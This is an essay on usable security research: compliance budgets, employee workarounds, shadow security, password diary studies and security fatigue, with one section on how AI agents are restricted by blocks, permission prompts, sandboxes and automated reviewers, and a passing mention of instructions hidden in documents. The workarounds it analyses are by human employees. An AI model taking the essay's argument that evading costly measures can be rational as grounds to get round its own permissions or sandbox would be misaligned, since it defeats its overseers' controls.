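# Compliance budgets and the rational rejection of costly security measures

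## Why security competes with the work people want to do

Security measures such as passwords, access permissions and encrypted drives protect information, but nearly all of them take effort to use, and people often skip or evade them. Researchers in usable security, the field that studies how people deal with such measures, have been looking for the reasons since the late 1990s. The question now also applies to AI systems that carry out work for a person, because developers and employers restrict what these systems may do, which can slow the work down.

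In a typical case, a team has a deadline today, but one member cannot open the folder of files they need because the permissions are wrong, and everybody knows that correcting them takes about a week. A colleague who has access emails the files instead. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, put a similar scenario to staff at an energy company, and the most popular answer was to email the restricted files. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied 118 people's experiences at a multinational company and traced much of the evasion there to the procedures for changing permissions.

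A person's primary task is the work they are trying to get done, as opposed to the security steps attached to it. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001), in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”*, use a distinction from interface design between fundamental tasks, which produce the result the person wants, and enabling tasks, which must be finished before a fundamental task can start. Logging in is an enabling task, and a person who cannot see its purpose will look for a way to avoid it. How long the login takes relative to the time spent using the system also matters. Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, cite an earlier finding that people would not spend a minute logging in to a system they meant to use for only a couple of minutes.

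Friction is the time, effort, delay and interruption that a security measure adds to the primary task. In her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse breaks it down into physical and mental work, plus the burden of failing, waiting and starting again. The burden of starting again is easy to overlook. One US government employee told Sasse, Steves and colleagues about going to fetch a login token, a small device that displays a changing code, which takes seconds to type. Someone stopped the employee in the hallway for a chat, and after logging in, the employee no longer had a clear idea of the message they had meant to send.

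Compliance means doing what the measure requires. A workaround is a way of completing the primary task while avoiding a security measure. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, uses the word more broadly, for getting past any obstacle at work, but also requires that a workaround be deliberate and serve a goal. That condition applies here too, so forgetting to lock a screen is not a workaround. In one of Alter's examples, nursing homes had an ordering system that blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff understood the block and got around it by entering the same drug several times until the total matched the doctor's order, when they could have discussed the dose with the doctor or the pharmacist.

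### Three explanations of non-compliance

The colleague may have emailed the files out of carelessness or without knowing the risk. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) described a general consensus at the time that most users were careless and unmotivated about security. If so, the remedy is to change how people behave. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) sorts the usual efforts into discipline, meaning warnings and sanctions, and persuasion, meaning awareness campaigns and training. Many practitioners have defended this view. Peter Bassill, the head of information security at a large company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the solution was 80% training and awareness and 20% technology to catch whatever got through.

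According to the design explanation, the security measure is at fault. Donald Norman, who argued in his books on everyday objects that most user error comes from poor design, told the same magazine that people turn to workarounds when a system becomes too secure. On this view, lecturing the colleague is useless, and the company should redesign the procedure, for instance by letting a team leader grant access in a few minutes.

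The remaining possibility is that the measure is not worth the time and effort it takes from the person. According to *Evaluating Password Advice* (2017), Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally in economic terms. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposed that organisations manage their employees' limited willingness to comply as they would manage money. On this view, organisations should add up the time each measure takes, and reduce it or drop the measure where the benefit is too small. For the restricted folder, somebody would have to ask whether the restriction prevents enough harm to justify a week's wait. If it doesn't, a smoother procedure for granting access would reduce the wasted effort but not eliminate it.

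Bad design adds effort, so explanations based on design and on effort often agree. They differ when a well-meant improvement doesn't reduce the total effort. *Users are not ungrateful* (Stajano, 2026) describes such a case with Pico, a system meant to replace memorised passwords by remembering a separate credential for each of a person's accounts. People said they hated passwords, yet those who tried the prototypes adopted them without much enthusiasm. The prototypes worked with only a small part of each person's accounts. Testers still needed passwords for the rest, and the notebooks and habits they used to manage them, so Pico was one more thing to manage. Refusing it was sensible if what mattered was the total effort rather than the quality of one login. Stajano concedes that the prototypes were also clunky, so bad design may explain some of the reluctance.

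Different employees may fail to comply for different reasons. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse report three causes from interviews at a large multinational: some employees did not know the policy or the risk, some found that compliance took too much time, and some could not comply because the official mechanism did not work.

### The 1999 study of password users

Adams and Sasse's study did more than any other to shift attention from careless users to badly designed security measures. It began because a large technology company was spending a lot of money resetting forgotten passwords and wanted to know why its staff had so much trouble with them. The article calls the company Organisation A; Sasse's slides identify it as BT, the British telecommunications company.

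Adams and Sasse began with a web questionnaire about how people chose, used and remembered their passwords, which drew 139 responses, about half from Organisation A and the rest from organisations around the world. They then held 30 in-depth interviews at Organisation A and at Organisation B, a construction-sector company, and let interviewees raise other matters. They analysed the answers using grounded theory, a social science method that builds categories from what people say rather than starting from a fixed hypothesis. They identified four factors: the number of passwords, their content, their fit with working practices, and what users believed about threats and the sensitivity of information.

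Part of the harm from having so many passwords came from rules meant to improve security. Employees who had to change a password every month wrote it down or chose something easy to guess. Half of the questionnaire respondents admitted to writing passwords down in some form. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to all. Many people also tried to satisfy the monthly rule by numbering a single word (name1, name2, name3). This made the passwords harder to remember, because similar items interfere with one another in memory, and people who could not recall which number was current went back to writing it down.

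Users had little idea what makes a password strong. One employee thought that a wife's maiden name would be safe from strangers. Both companies had stopped issuing system-generated passwords and let staff choose their own, but had seldom passed on the known rules for choosing well. Some users also thought their user names were secrets they had to memorise, which doubled the number of items they believed they had to remember.

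The study's best evidence for the design explanation is its findings on working practices. Organisation A used individual passwords for teamwork, and users thought shared passwords would suit the work better. Organisation B did the reverse, using group passwords for personal information such as email, and its staff emphatically rejected the policy. General indifference to security would not produce this pattern. People in both companies objected to mechanisms that did not match how they worked, and in Organisation B they objected because the protection was too weak.

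Beliefs about threats mattered too. One manager saw no problem with hacking because there had never been any visible sign of it. Users regarded personnel files as sensitive but often considered customer databases and financial data less so. In Organisation B, where physical and computer security were poor and everybody could see the danger, users took exemplary care of their own passwords.

Adams and Sasse connect these findings in what they call a vicious circle. Security departments considered users inherently insecure and told them as little as possible, following a need-to-know principle inherited from the military. Users who knew of no threat saw the rules as a burden on their real work and circumvented them. The departments took this as confirmation that users were insecure and introduced stricter mechanisms, which demanded even more effort. To break the circle, Adams and Sasse recommended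 explaining real threats to users, giving them feedback while they choose a password, reducing the number of passwords, and fitting mechanisms to the way teams work. Organisation A decided to introduce a single login for staff with many passwords. It also installed a program that tried to crack employees' passwords and advised those whose passwords it cracked.

The study is limited because it relies on what people were willing to report, half of them skipped the most awkward question, and the interviews come from two companies. It also leaves much of the ignorance explanation intact, since Adams and Sasse say outright that inadequate knowledge lay at the root of insecure behaviour. But they blamed that ignorance on security departments, which had chosen not to give users the knowledge they lacked.

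BT's security staff believed that a few careless repeat offenders, defined as employees needing six or more resets a month, were behind the rising number of password reset requests. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich went through six months of help desk logs and found that other users accounted for 91.7% of resets, so a careless minority was not the main cause. Of the calls from supposed repeat offenders, 30% came from temporary staff, largely because of administrative problems. The researchers also claimed that more than 90% of users could not cope with their passwords, but this does not follow, because the 91.7% is a share of resets, not of people.

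Sasse, Steves and colleagues credit the 1999 article with laying the foundation of usable security, together with Whitten and Tygar's study from the same year of why people failed to use encryption software. Stajano still reads the article as having established that the problem was inconsiderate design, not careless users. That reading somewhat overstates the original evidence, but it fairly describes the article's influence on researchers. Security departments changed their views less, and in 2014 Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse were still describing experts who attributed non-compliance to a lack of understanding and responded with education campaigns.

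### Four responses to a burdensome measure

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse complain that past research has treated compliance as binary. People in the password studies responded in more varied ways, and at least four responses are worth distinguishing.

Some people comply carefully, doing what the measure requires in a way that provides the protection, as the staff of Organisation B did with their own passwords. With the restricted folder, careful compliance means requesting access, waiting the week and missing the deadline.

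Others comply in form only. An employee who changes a password from name1 to name2 has obeyed the rule on monthly changes, but an attacker who knew the old password needs very few guesses to find the new one. A manager who approves every access request without reading it does the same. This is hard to detect because the records look the same as they would if everyone had taken care.

A workaround in the strict sense means skipping the security step altogether to get the primary task done, for example by emailing the files or borrowing a colleague's password. According to Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, official security staff and higher management usually do not see workarounds either. They warn against taking a lack of complaints as a sign that all is well.

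Finally, people abandon the task, or the part of it that would trigger the measure. The best evidence comes from the US government organisation where Sasse, Steves and colleagues asked 23 employees to log every authentication for a day and then interviewed nearly all of them. One employee never wanted an official laptop because its encrypted drive would have meant logging in twice. Employees who refused laptops were out of reach on business trips, and colleagues waited several days for answers they needed. Others logged in from home less often, and some reported dropping new ideas because pursuing them would have meant a battle with security. Nobody in these examples broke a rule or exposed any data, so a security audit would find nothing wrong. The sample was small and the data were self-reported, so the lost work cannot be quantified.

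An organisation that counts only violations will therefore miss much of the reaction to a new measure. Violations can even fall while the measure is failing, if people who used to evade it start complying in form only or give up the work.

### AI agents and four ways to restrict them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task for a user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) explains that developers build agents by combining a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that lets it run external tools. If a user asks an agent to send files to a colleague, it could find the folder, write the email and send it. It could also pick the wrong folder or follow an instruction that an outsider had hidden in a document. Developers, employers and users restrict agents for these reasons,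 and four methods are common.

A flat block rules out a class of actions. If it covers email attachments, the agent cannot attach a file, however good the reason.

With a permission prompt, the agent stops before an action so the user can allow or refuse it. The files can be sent today only if the user is there to answer, and the user has to interrupt other work to judge the request.

A sandbox is an environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. An agent working in a sandbox on copies of a few chosen files doesn't need to prompt the user for permission. The user notices the sandbox only when the task requires something outside it, such as the restricted folder or the mail server.

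An automated reviewer is a model that checks each action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. This spares the user most interruptions, but the user then relies on the reviewer's decisions, such as whether a colleague should have certain files. A wrong refusal holds up the work just as a blanket ban would.

In each case the restriction applies to the agent but inconveniences the person who wanted the files sent. That person can often change the restrictions, unlike the employee facing a week's wait for access, because many agents let users set at least some of them. In the Claude chatbot, for example, Michael and Roesner found three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval, and blocked.

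## The compliance budget: a limit on how much security effort people accept

Whether people accept a new security step may depend on how many they already follow. Beautement and colleagues used this idea to define the compliance budget, the total perceived security effort a person will accept before they stop complying. They had interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They argued that low compliance can limit what an organisation's security measures achieve.

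Seventeen interviews are enough to collect people's reasons but too few to estimate the size of anyone's budget. Much of the model's detail comes from later restatements by the same circle of researchers. Sasse lists the costs in her slides. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse restate the model in their study of an energy company, as does Kirlappos in a 2016 doctoral thesis, which Sasse supervised.

### What people weigh

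Suppose an employee has to encrypt a file before sending it to a client. According to Beautement and colleagues, whether the employee does so depends on the drawbacks and benefits for the employee and on those the employee perceives for the organisation. Expected drawbacks count as well as actual ones. For example, someone who once spent an afternoon helping a client open an encrypted file will expect to do it again.

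Sasse's list also includes risks. Employees think about falling behind with their work, being sanctioned, and the organisation losing money or its reputation. They give more weight to risks that seem more likely, which tends to favour the primary task. Most of the energy company's staff who commented on the scenario about restricted files described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, while the risk from breaking the security policy was only potential.

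Security rules can burden people even when following them takes almost no time. Kirlappos's thesis uses Weirich's (2005) classification, in which compliance can slow the primary task, cut people off from something useful such as working from home, make colleagues trust them less, or harm their image. Refusing to lend a colleague a password takes a few seconds, but the colleague may resent it for months, and others may think the person who refused is paranoid or a poor team player.

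### Perceived cost and measured cost

Sasse's slides rank perceived cost above measurable cost because employees decide whether to comply, and they do so without timing the task first. Some password measurements show that perceived cost nonetheless has a real basis.

In *Systematic Decision Making in Security Management*, Arnell, Beautement and colleagues timed people typing passwords in a laboratory and found an average of 4.53 seconds per attempt. They also asked 32 people at a university and an investment bank to keep a diary of their password use for a week. The diaries recorded 982 entries, or about 31 per person. At 4.53 seconds each, that is a little over two minutes of typing per person a week, which seems a small burden.

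The diaries also recorded five forgotten passwords. In one of the organisations, a reset took two hours on average to spread through the computer systems, and until then the user had no access to many services. If all five people had waited that long, they would have lost ten hours between them, against about an hour and a quarter for typing all 982 passwords. People who dread passwords because they once lost a morning to a forgotten one may therefore have a better estimate of the time passwords take up than a manager who has only timed the typing. Sasse's slides mention users who spend 30 minutes a day logging in.

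Arnell and colleagues used their measurements in a simulation that compared minimum password lengths of 6 and 12 characters. It scored each policy on security breaches, lost productivity and help desk spending. The longer minimum scored better, provided the help desk had enough staff to handle the extra resets. But the score left out any effect longer passwords might have on employees' willingness to follow other security measures, such as encryption and software updates. If the compliance budget account is right, including that effect could change the result.

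### How the load builds up

According to Sasse's slides, perceived load accumulates over tasks. Kirlappos's thesis describes the budget as cumulative and limited. A password rule and an encryption rule use up the same person's tolerance, even though they may come from different departments and guard against different attacks.

Security training also uses up the compliance budget. Kirlappos argues that courses often flood employees with generic information, little of it relevant to their jobs, and that employees exhaust their limited resources for security trying to make sense of it. If so, an awareness campaign can leave people less willing to do what it recommends.

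Demands can also add up to more than people are able to do. *Evaluating Password Advice* cites a finding by Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot that a rule requiring strong passwords and forbidding reuse becomes effectively impossible to follow as the number of accounts grows. That is a limit on memory. The compliance budget is a limit on willingness, which people reach while they are still able to comply.

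The point where this happens is called the compliance threshold. Accounts of the model differ on how abrupt it is. In one summary of Beautement and colleagues, compliance wanes past a certain point, which suggests a gradual decline. Kirlappos writes in his thesis that non-compliance is inevitable once friction has exhausted the budget, which sounds more like a sudden drop. The difference matters to anyone adding a security measure, because if the decline is gradual, each addition reduces compliance a little, but if it is sudden, several additions may do no visible harm before a small one does a lot.

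The threshold also varies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 2008 research, it depends on the organisation's culture, how visible its monitoring is, how consistently it applies sanctions, and how much it asks of people and when. Timing deserves more attention than it usually gets. Grossman (2009), in the column *Human factors*, imagined logging in to six machines with six passwords. Doing this in the morning and again after lunch is annoying but tolerable, but it becomes unbearable if the machines log the user out after every two minutes without typing. Deadlines have a similar effect. Kirlappos gives the example of someone who needs information urgently and uses a personal computer to get around the company's web filter.

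These influences are of two kinds, which the restatements tend to conflate. Visible monitoring and consistent sanctions give employees more reason to comply, so they may tolerate more effort. Better design reduces the effort that compliance takes without changing how much employees will tolerate. For this reason, *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making the secure option the default, so that being insecure takes extra effort.

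### An invented example: 20 minutes a week

Suppose an employee will tolerate 20 minutes of security effort a week, where the minutes stand for effort as the employee perceives it. Encrypting files for clients takes 8 minutes, locking the screen and logging back in takes 3, and installing software updates takes 6. The total is 17, so the employee complies with all three measures and has 3 minutes to spare.

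The company then asks staff to label every document by sensitivity, which takes 10 minutes a week. The total rises to 27 minutes, so the employee has to save at least 7 minutes somewhere.

| What the employee drops | Minutes that remain | Within the 20 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | No |
| Labelling | 17 | Yes |
| Encryption | 19 | Yes |
| Updates | 21 | No |
| Screen locking | 24 | No |
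| Updates and screen locking | 18 | Yes |

The employee would most obviously ignore the new rule, but the company may have made that impossible, say by setting up its software so that nobody can save a document without a label. The employee then stops encrypting files, or keeps encrypting and gives up both updates and screen locking. If unencrypted files are the greater danger, the new rule has made the company less secure, even though its reports show that everybody labels their documents.

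The employee could also comply in form only, by labelling every document "internal" without reading it. If that takes 2 minutes a week, the total is 19 minutes and the employee doesn't have to drop anything. The labels are then worthless, but the reports look just as good.

### What sets the budget apart from judging each measure alone

In Herley's argument, employees have reason to refuse a security measure if it takes more effort than it is worth to them, even if they have no fixed budget for compliance. The compliance budget adds that this decision also depends on the other measures they are asked to follow.

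Let *c* be the burden a measure places on an employee, in minutes, and let *b* be its benefit, measured as the most minutes the employee would give for the protection. Employees who judge each measure alone comply whenever *b* is greater than *c*. Introducing labels changes neither the burden nor the benefit of encryption, so these employees keep encrypting.

With a shared budget *T*, the employee looks for the set of measures with the largest total *b* − *c* whose total *c* is at most *T*. This is a knapsack problem. Suppose the employee values encryption at 12 minutes, updates at 9 and screen locking at 5. Their net benefits are then 4, 3 and 2, so all three are worth doing. If compulsory labelling takes 10 of the 20 minutes, the remaining 10 are enough for either encryption alone, with a net benefit of 4, or updates and screen locking together, with a net benefit of 5. The employee therefore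 drops encryption, even though it has the largest net benefit of the three.

Real employees don't solve knapsack problems, so the prediction is only approximate, but a new demand should still lower compliance with older measures that have not changed. Economists would call this effect a spillover.

Direct tests of the compliance budget seem to be scarce, and the closest evidence is about general workload. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, a study of how hospital staff respond to emails that trick people into opening harmful links, found a relationship between workload and non-compliance. Busy nurses may have no tolerance left for checking emails. But they also have more pressing uses for their time, so they would check less carefully even if they judged each email separately. The finding is consistent with both explanations and doesn't favour the compliance budget.

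Even a clear demonstration of spillover would leave two other explanations possible, one of which is resentment. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse point out that employees blame cumbersome mechanisms on the people who enforce them, and may then be sceptical of anything from those people, including sensible and well-designed measures. Labelling could put people off encryption in this way even if they had plenty of time for both. Resentment should depend more on how pointless a measure seems than on how many minutes it takes, and it might well outlast the measure that caused it.

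The other possibility is that security work becomes more burdensome per minute as it adds up. The first few minutes may come out of a coffee break and the next few out of the work itself. Ten minutes of labelling would then make every minute of encryption more of a burden, and some people would stop encrypting even without a fixed limit on what they will accept. This is close to the compliance budget, and may even be a better description of what its supporters have in mind. It predicts that compliance will decline gradually from the first added minute, whereas a strict budget predicts no change until the 3 spare minutes are gone.

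### Fatigue, habituation and depleted self-control

People most often confuse the compliance budget with security fatigue, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined as a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. Grossman's 2009 column used the phrase "security fatigue" while discussing Sasse's research, and treated the two ideas as more or less the same. The phrase became much better known through *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, which NIST published in October 2016.

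*How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* draws on interviews that were already five years old when it appeared. NIST's researchers spoke to 40 people from the Washington, D.C., area and central Pennsylvania between January and March 2011. They asked about online activity and security in general and had no questions on fatigue. More than half of the participants still brought up something like it, so the interviewers probably did not suggest the idea. But the researchers did not set out to measure fatigue, and 40 interviews cannot show that it caused anyone's behaviour.

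Participants said they were tired of remembering user names and passwords, and one had stopped paying attention to warnings. Mary Theofanos, one of the researchers, said that people who once had a single password at work now had to remember 25 or 30. NIST links this weariness to resignation and a sense of lost control, and links those feelings to avoiding decisions, choosing the easiest option, acting on impulse and failing to follow the rules.

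Some participants doubted that making an effort would bring much benefit, and these doubts have little to do with being tired. Many didn't feel important enough for anyone to want their information, and knew nobody who had been hacked. Others thought security was the job of their bank or the online store, or asked what they could do when large organisations fell victim so often.

Fatigue is a state a person is in, whereas the compliance budget is a limit on what a person will agree to do. Someone who is sick of passwords may still follow every rule, perhaps because the employer checks, and someone who feels fresh may decline to label documents because there are better uses for the time. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), a study of computing students, treats the two as separate but related theories. To reduce fatigue, NIST recommends limiting the number of security decisions people have to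 make, making the right action simple and keeping decisions consistent. A manager worried about compliance budgets could follow the same advice.

Because fatigue is such a plausible explanation, researchers can also be too quick to accept it. *Determinants of information security policy compliance* found no statistically significant relationship between how threatened employees felt and whether they intended to comply. It attributes this to alarmist corporate warnings, which it says cause severe security fatigue and lead employees to tune out. That may be true, but the result would be the same if employees believed in the threat and thought the policy useless against it.

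Habit may be a more useful link between fatigue and the budget. At the 2016 *Workshop on Security Fatigue*, held by the computing research association USENIX, Parkin, Krol, Becker and Sasse distinguished unconscious routines from tasks that need conscious attention. Conscious attention helps people adapt to a new situation but is tiring and prone to error. Routines take little effort, but people following them may miss a sign that something is different this time. If this is right, the effort a measure takes changes as people get used to it. Labelling might take 10 minutes of perceived effort in the first month and 4 by the summer, though people would also be labelling less carefully by then. A company that gave up after two weeks would have overestimated the burden.

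Habituation is a decline in attention to a signal that people see repeatedly, usually without consequence. *Organizational science and cybersecurity* cites experiments in which it set in after a few exposures to security warnings. It happens without any conscious decision, even when a warning takes only a second to read. Changing how the warning looks might win back some attention, but it wouldn't persuade someone who has noticed the warning and doesn't want to spend ten minutes acting on it.

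According to an older psychological theory, often called ego depletion, self-control draws on a resource that runs down with use, so resisting one temptation leaves less strength for the next. The theory has been seriously disputed since 2016, when more than 20 laboratories jointly repeated a depletion experiment and found an effect close to zero. NIST explains security fatigue in a fairly similar way, as a result of the decision fatigue people suffer when they face more security decisions than they can manage. Descriptions of the compliance budget sometimes resemble the theory too, as when Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse write that employees feel their time and effort being drained. But the compliance budget doesn't depend on ego depletion, because people can run out of time for security, or of reasons to give it more time, even when their self-control is intact.

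### A logic for the compliance budget

In 2016 Anderson, McCusker and Pym wrote a temporal logic for the compliance budget to make the model precise. A temporal logic is a formal language for statements that can be true at one time and false at another. They used one instead of putting numbers in the model, as the invented example does, because the quantities are so hard to establish. The logic's basic objects are histories, which are sequences of events, and sets of preferences. It allows for uncertainty, to make up for the lack of measurements, and for preference updates, which represent people changing their behaviour after a change of policy.

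In *A History Based Logic for Dynamic Preference Updates*, Başkent and McCusker (2019) model how preferences depend on past events. Most people prefer chocolate to tofu, but somebody who has just eaten a lot of chocolate may not. A model that simply ranks chocolate above tofu can't represent this change, so Başkent and McCusker let people rank whole sequences of events, or histories. They write *H* ⪯ *H′* when a person likes history *H′* at least as much as *H*. They also write ♦φ when φ is attainable without loss, meaning that φ is true in some history at least as good as the present one.

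In a security example, *H* might be a day on which an employee labels ten documents and then encrypts a file, and *H′* the same day without the encryption. An employee may rank *H′* higher, yet prefer to encrypt on a day with no labelling. These preferences are consistent as a ranking of whole days, although they look inconsistent if encrypting is treated as a single choice. They express the central claim of the compliance budget without measuring effort in time. A security manager could use such a logic to check whether a set of assumptions about employees implies what the manager expects from a new policy.

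The logic cannot be used to find the threshold. In Başkent and McCusker's version, no formula can express the length of a history, so "after the tenth label" has no meaning unless the modeller has marked the histories to which it applies. A person's preferences also stay fixed as time passes within the model, and changing them requires changing the model itself. Both restrictions are reasonable for a logic, but facts about how much people tolerate have to come from outside it.

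### A stock, a rate or a metaphor

The word "budget" is ambiguous. It could mean a stock of effort that security demands deplete and rest restores, or a rate, such as a certain amount of effort per week. It could also be a metaphor for the fact that busy people resent interruptions, in which case no separate quantity exists.

The restatements contain some support for each reading. Describing the budget as drained or exhausted suggests a stock. Beautement and colleagues compare it to a financial budget, which suggests an allowance for some period. Kirlappos writes that deadlines reduce the effort people will put into security, which could happen without anything being used up, because the deadline alone makes each minute more valuable.

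An experiment could test whether the compliance budget is a stock of tolerance that recovers with rest, a weekly allowance, or only a metaphor. A company could introduce labelling in a random half of its teams and record encryption, updates and screen locking in all of them. Lower compliance with these older measures in the labelling teams would be evidence of spillover. The company could then give some labelling teams all their labelling on Monday and spread it over the week for the others. If tolerance is a stock, the Monday teams should neglect their other measures on Monday afternoon and recover after some rest. If it is a weekly allowance, neglect should depend on the week's total, and people who plan ahead should show no particular drop on Monday. If the budget is only a metaphor, compliance should follow deadlines and be good in a quiet week, however many labels people have to apply.

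Removing a measure would be just as informative. If people have a budget of either kind, those who no longer have to label documents should resume some of what they had dropped fairly soon, without any persuasion. Resentment would probably fade more slowly, so if that were the cause, compliance would take longer to recover.

The researchers would also have to vary the size of the added demand to tell whether employees have a fixed limit or find each extra minute harder to spare. They would need to follow individuals, because averages could hide fixed limits. If one employee's limit is 18 minutes, another's 23 and another's 31, each may stop abruptly while the company's average compliance falls gradually. The researchers would also need records of what people did, because the hospital study found that intending to comply was unrelated to complying. Records have weaknesses too, as the worthless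 labels show, so somebody would have to check a sample of the work.

Unless load is measured independently of compliance, the model risks fitting any result, because people who comply can be said to have budget left and people who don't can be said to have run out. Sasse's slides describe laboratory studies meant to provide such a measure, using a modified version of NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. The studies aimed to measure perceived effort and disruption and to find an "operating point" between ease of use and resistance to attack. Such ratings could show, for example, that labelling feels twice as burdensome as encryption. It is harder to learn in a laboratory how much burden people will accept, because participants have set the time aside and have no deadlines of their own to meet.

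It is also unclear who could manage the budget outside a single company. Grossman observed that a person deals with many companies, none of which gains by cooperating with the others. An online broker has no reason to simplify its account-unlocking procedure for a customer who has just spent the evening on a social network's privacy settings. Each company can regard its own demand as small, and only the customer faces the total.

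## How employees go around controls to finish their work

Most employees reported breaking security policy in their day-to-day work when Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse studied a major energy company with staff in the US and the UK. The 126 interviews covered what employees knew of the policy, how they circumvented it and what risks they thought they were taking. Such research needs people who will admit to breaking rules, and the company encouraged staff to take part and publicly promised that there would be no reprisals.

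Half of the employees interviewed shared passwords so that colleagues without the right permissions could use a system they needed. They said that getting permissions changed "would take ages", and they expected colleagues to do the same for them. 53% had used personal, unencrypted USB drives to give colleagues data they considered sensitive, because this was faster and easier than using the company's encrypted drives. These percentages are less exact than they look, because the researchers analysed all 126 interviews for access control, which presumably includes password sharing, but only a subset of unstated size for everything else.

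The researchers then surveyed 1,256 employees using scenarios based on the interviews. In the scenario about the restricted folder, the most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the files to the whole work group. This is not an estimate of how many employees would break the rule, because all four options were non-compliant and nobody could choose to wait a week for access. Random answers would have given each option 25%. The severity rating is more informative, because the people who chose to email the files rated it 4 out of 5 as a breach of policy, which shows that they recognised it as serious and still preferred it to the other options.

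Another scenario involved an employee who had no encrypted USB stick. The most popular answer was to borrow one from a colleague, with using an unencrypted stick less than 1% behind. Many employees would apparently choose the safer option if a colleague could provide it quickly.

### Too costly, pointless or impossible

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse distinguish employees who find compliance too burdensome from those who see little point in it and those who cannot comply. Only the first group is clear evidence that people reject security measures when the burden outweighs the benefit.

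An employee who lends a colleague a password usually knows the rule and has some idea of the risk. The official procedure for getting the colleague access works, but it takes days. The employee lends the password to avoid that delay, and would probably use the official procedure if it took five minutes.

Employees who see little point in a measure often misunderstand what it protects against. Some at the energy company thought the files on their laptops were safe because Windows asked for a password, but that password only controlled logging in. Others thought that deleting files from a USB drive was enough, although deleted data can easily be recovered. Suppose encryption takes ten minutes, but an employee thinks it is worth only two because deleting the files afterwards seems just as safe. The employee therefore declines to use it. If they learned that deleted files can be recovered, they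 might decide encryption was worth fifteen minutes and start using it. They refused because of a false belief, so their refusal is weak evidence of whether encryption is worth the effort.

When compliance is impossible, employees can't weigh whether it is worth the effort. Some copied files to their laptops because their network drive was full, and others had encrypted drives that were too small for the files. They could use a workaround or leave the work undone. These cases don't show how much effort people tolerate, even if we describe the effort of complying as infinite. Some cases are borderline, because an employee with a full network drive might be able to get more space by asking and waiting. Compliance would then be possible but take more time and effort.

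The same act can belong to any of these groups. One person uses an unencrypted drive because it is quicker, another because they trust that deleting the files will protect them, and a third because the encrypted drive is too small. The 53% may include all three, as well as people who didn't know the rule and so were not deliberately working around it.

### Shadow security

Many employees who broke the rules were still trying to protect the company's information. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse noticed this in what appears to be the same set of interviews, and analysed 118 of them again. They introduced the term "shadow security" for the protective practices that security-conscious employees devise when they think they cannot follow the official policy. The name comes from "shadow IT", the technology that staff obtain without their IT department.

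In shadow security, employees replace the measure they avoid with one of their own. For example, 37 of the 118 participants wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used, then took some precaution to protect the notes. Twelve kept working copies of files on their laptops because of problems with the remote connection, and one of them moved the files back to the network at the end of the day.

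All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Twenty said that their colleagues' actions encouraged them to be secure. One had a teammate who would turn people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked. These answers suggest that employees do care about security, although people who volunteer for an interview about security may care more than most.

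The substitutes can still be unsafe when employees mean well. The employee who copied files to an unencrypted stick and then deleted them admitted that this "isn't perfect", but may not have known that the deleted files could be recovered. Practices also vary between teams, because employees learn about security from the people around them. Fifty-seven participants said they made sense of security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues, yet none of the three managers in the study had received security training.

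Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse sometimes use their term "shadow security" too loosely. They report that 43 employees resorted to unofficial practices when security blocked their work. Their example is an employee who said the first thing they learned was to have outsiders change a file's extension so that it would get past the filter. This defeats the filter without putting another safeguard in its place, so the counts don't show how many employees practised shadow security in the strict sense.

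Technical enforcement can prevent such practices, but employees may resent it or find more laborious ways around it. One participant carried two laptops because they couldn't do all their tasks on the locked one. The researchers note that this could quickly use up a person's compliance budget, and the employee might then travel with only the less restricted machine.

In his thesis, Kirlappos extended the work to a second large organisation, for a total of 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses. He also examined trust between employees, meaning their willingness to leave themselves or the organisation exposed to what a colleague might do. Lending a password is an example, and Kirlappos concludes that such trust prevails over security.

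### Two password policies compared

The password diaries that Arnell and colleagues used for their simulation can also be used to compare a stricter policy with a more lenient one. For *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, Inglesant and Sasse (2010) interviewed the 15 diary keepers at the university and the 17 at the financial company about the passwords they had recorded.

| | University | Financial company |
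|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 or 8 characters | At least 6 characters |
| Compulsory change | Every 4 months | Every 90 days |
| New password | Not similar to the last 12 | Not identical to the last 9 |
| People who wrote down their main password | 9 of 15 | None of 17 |

The company required more frequent password changes than the university, but its staff could make small changes, such as altering a number. University staff had to invent a new password each time, and one said this had become so difficult that they had to write the password down. Inglesant and Sasse blame the combination of strength requirements, frequent changes and the ban on similar passwords, because people had barely learned one difficult password before they had to replace it.

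The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 12 of the 17 company participants belonged to a security team and may have been reluctant to write down a password under any policy. At least three of the company's other five participants, who worked in human resources, described very weak passwords, such as an object on their desk followed by a number. Compared with the university's policy, the company's lenient rules left fewer passwords on paper, where a visitor might find them, but more that an attacker could guess.

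The diaries also show that frequency of use is a poor guide to how much a measure bothers people. Unlocking screens accounted for 317 of the 982 recorded password uses, more than any other activity, yet the company's staff didn't find it very disruptive. They were usually returning from a break, such as getting a drink, so it didn't interrupt anything. At the university, by contrast, one participant kept postponing a compulsory password change because they were too busy to risk forgetting the new password and losing access for two hours.

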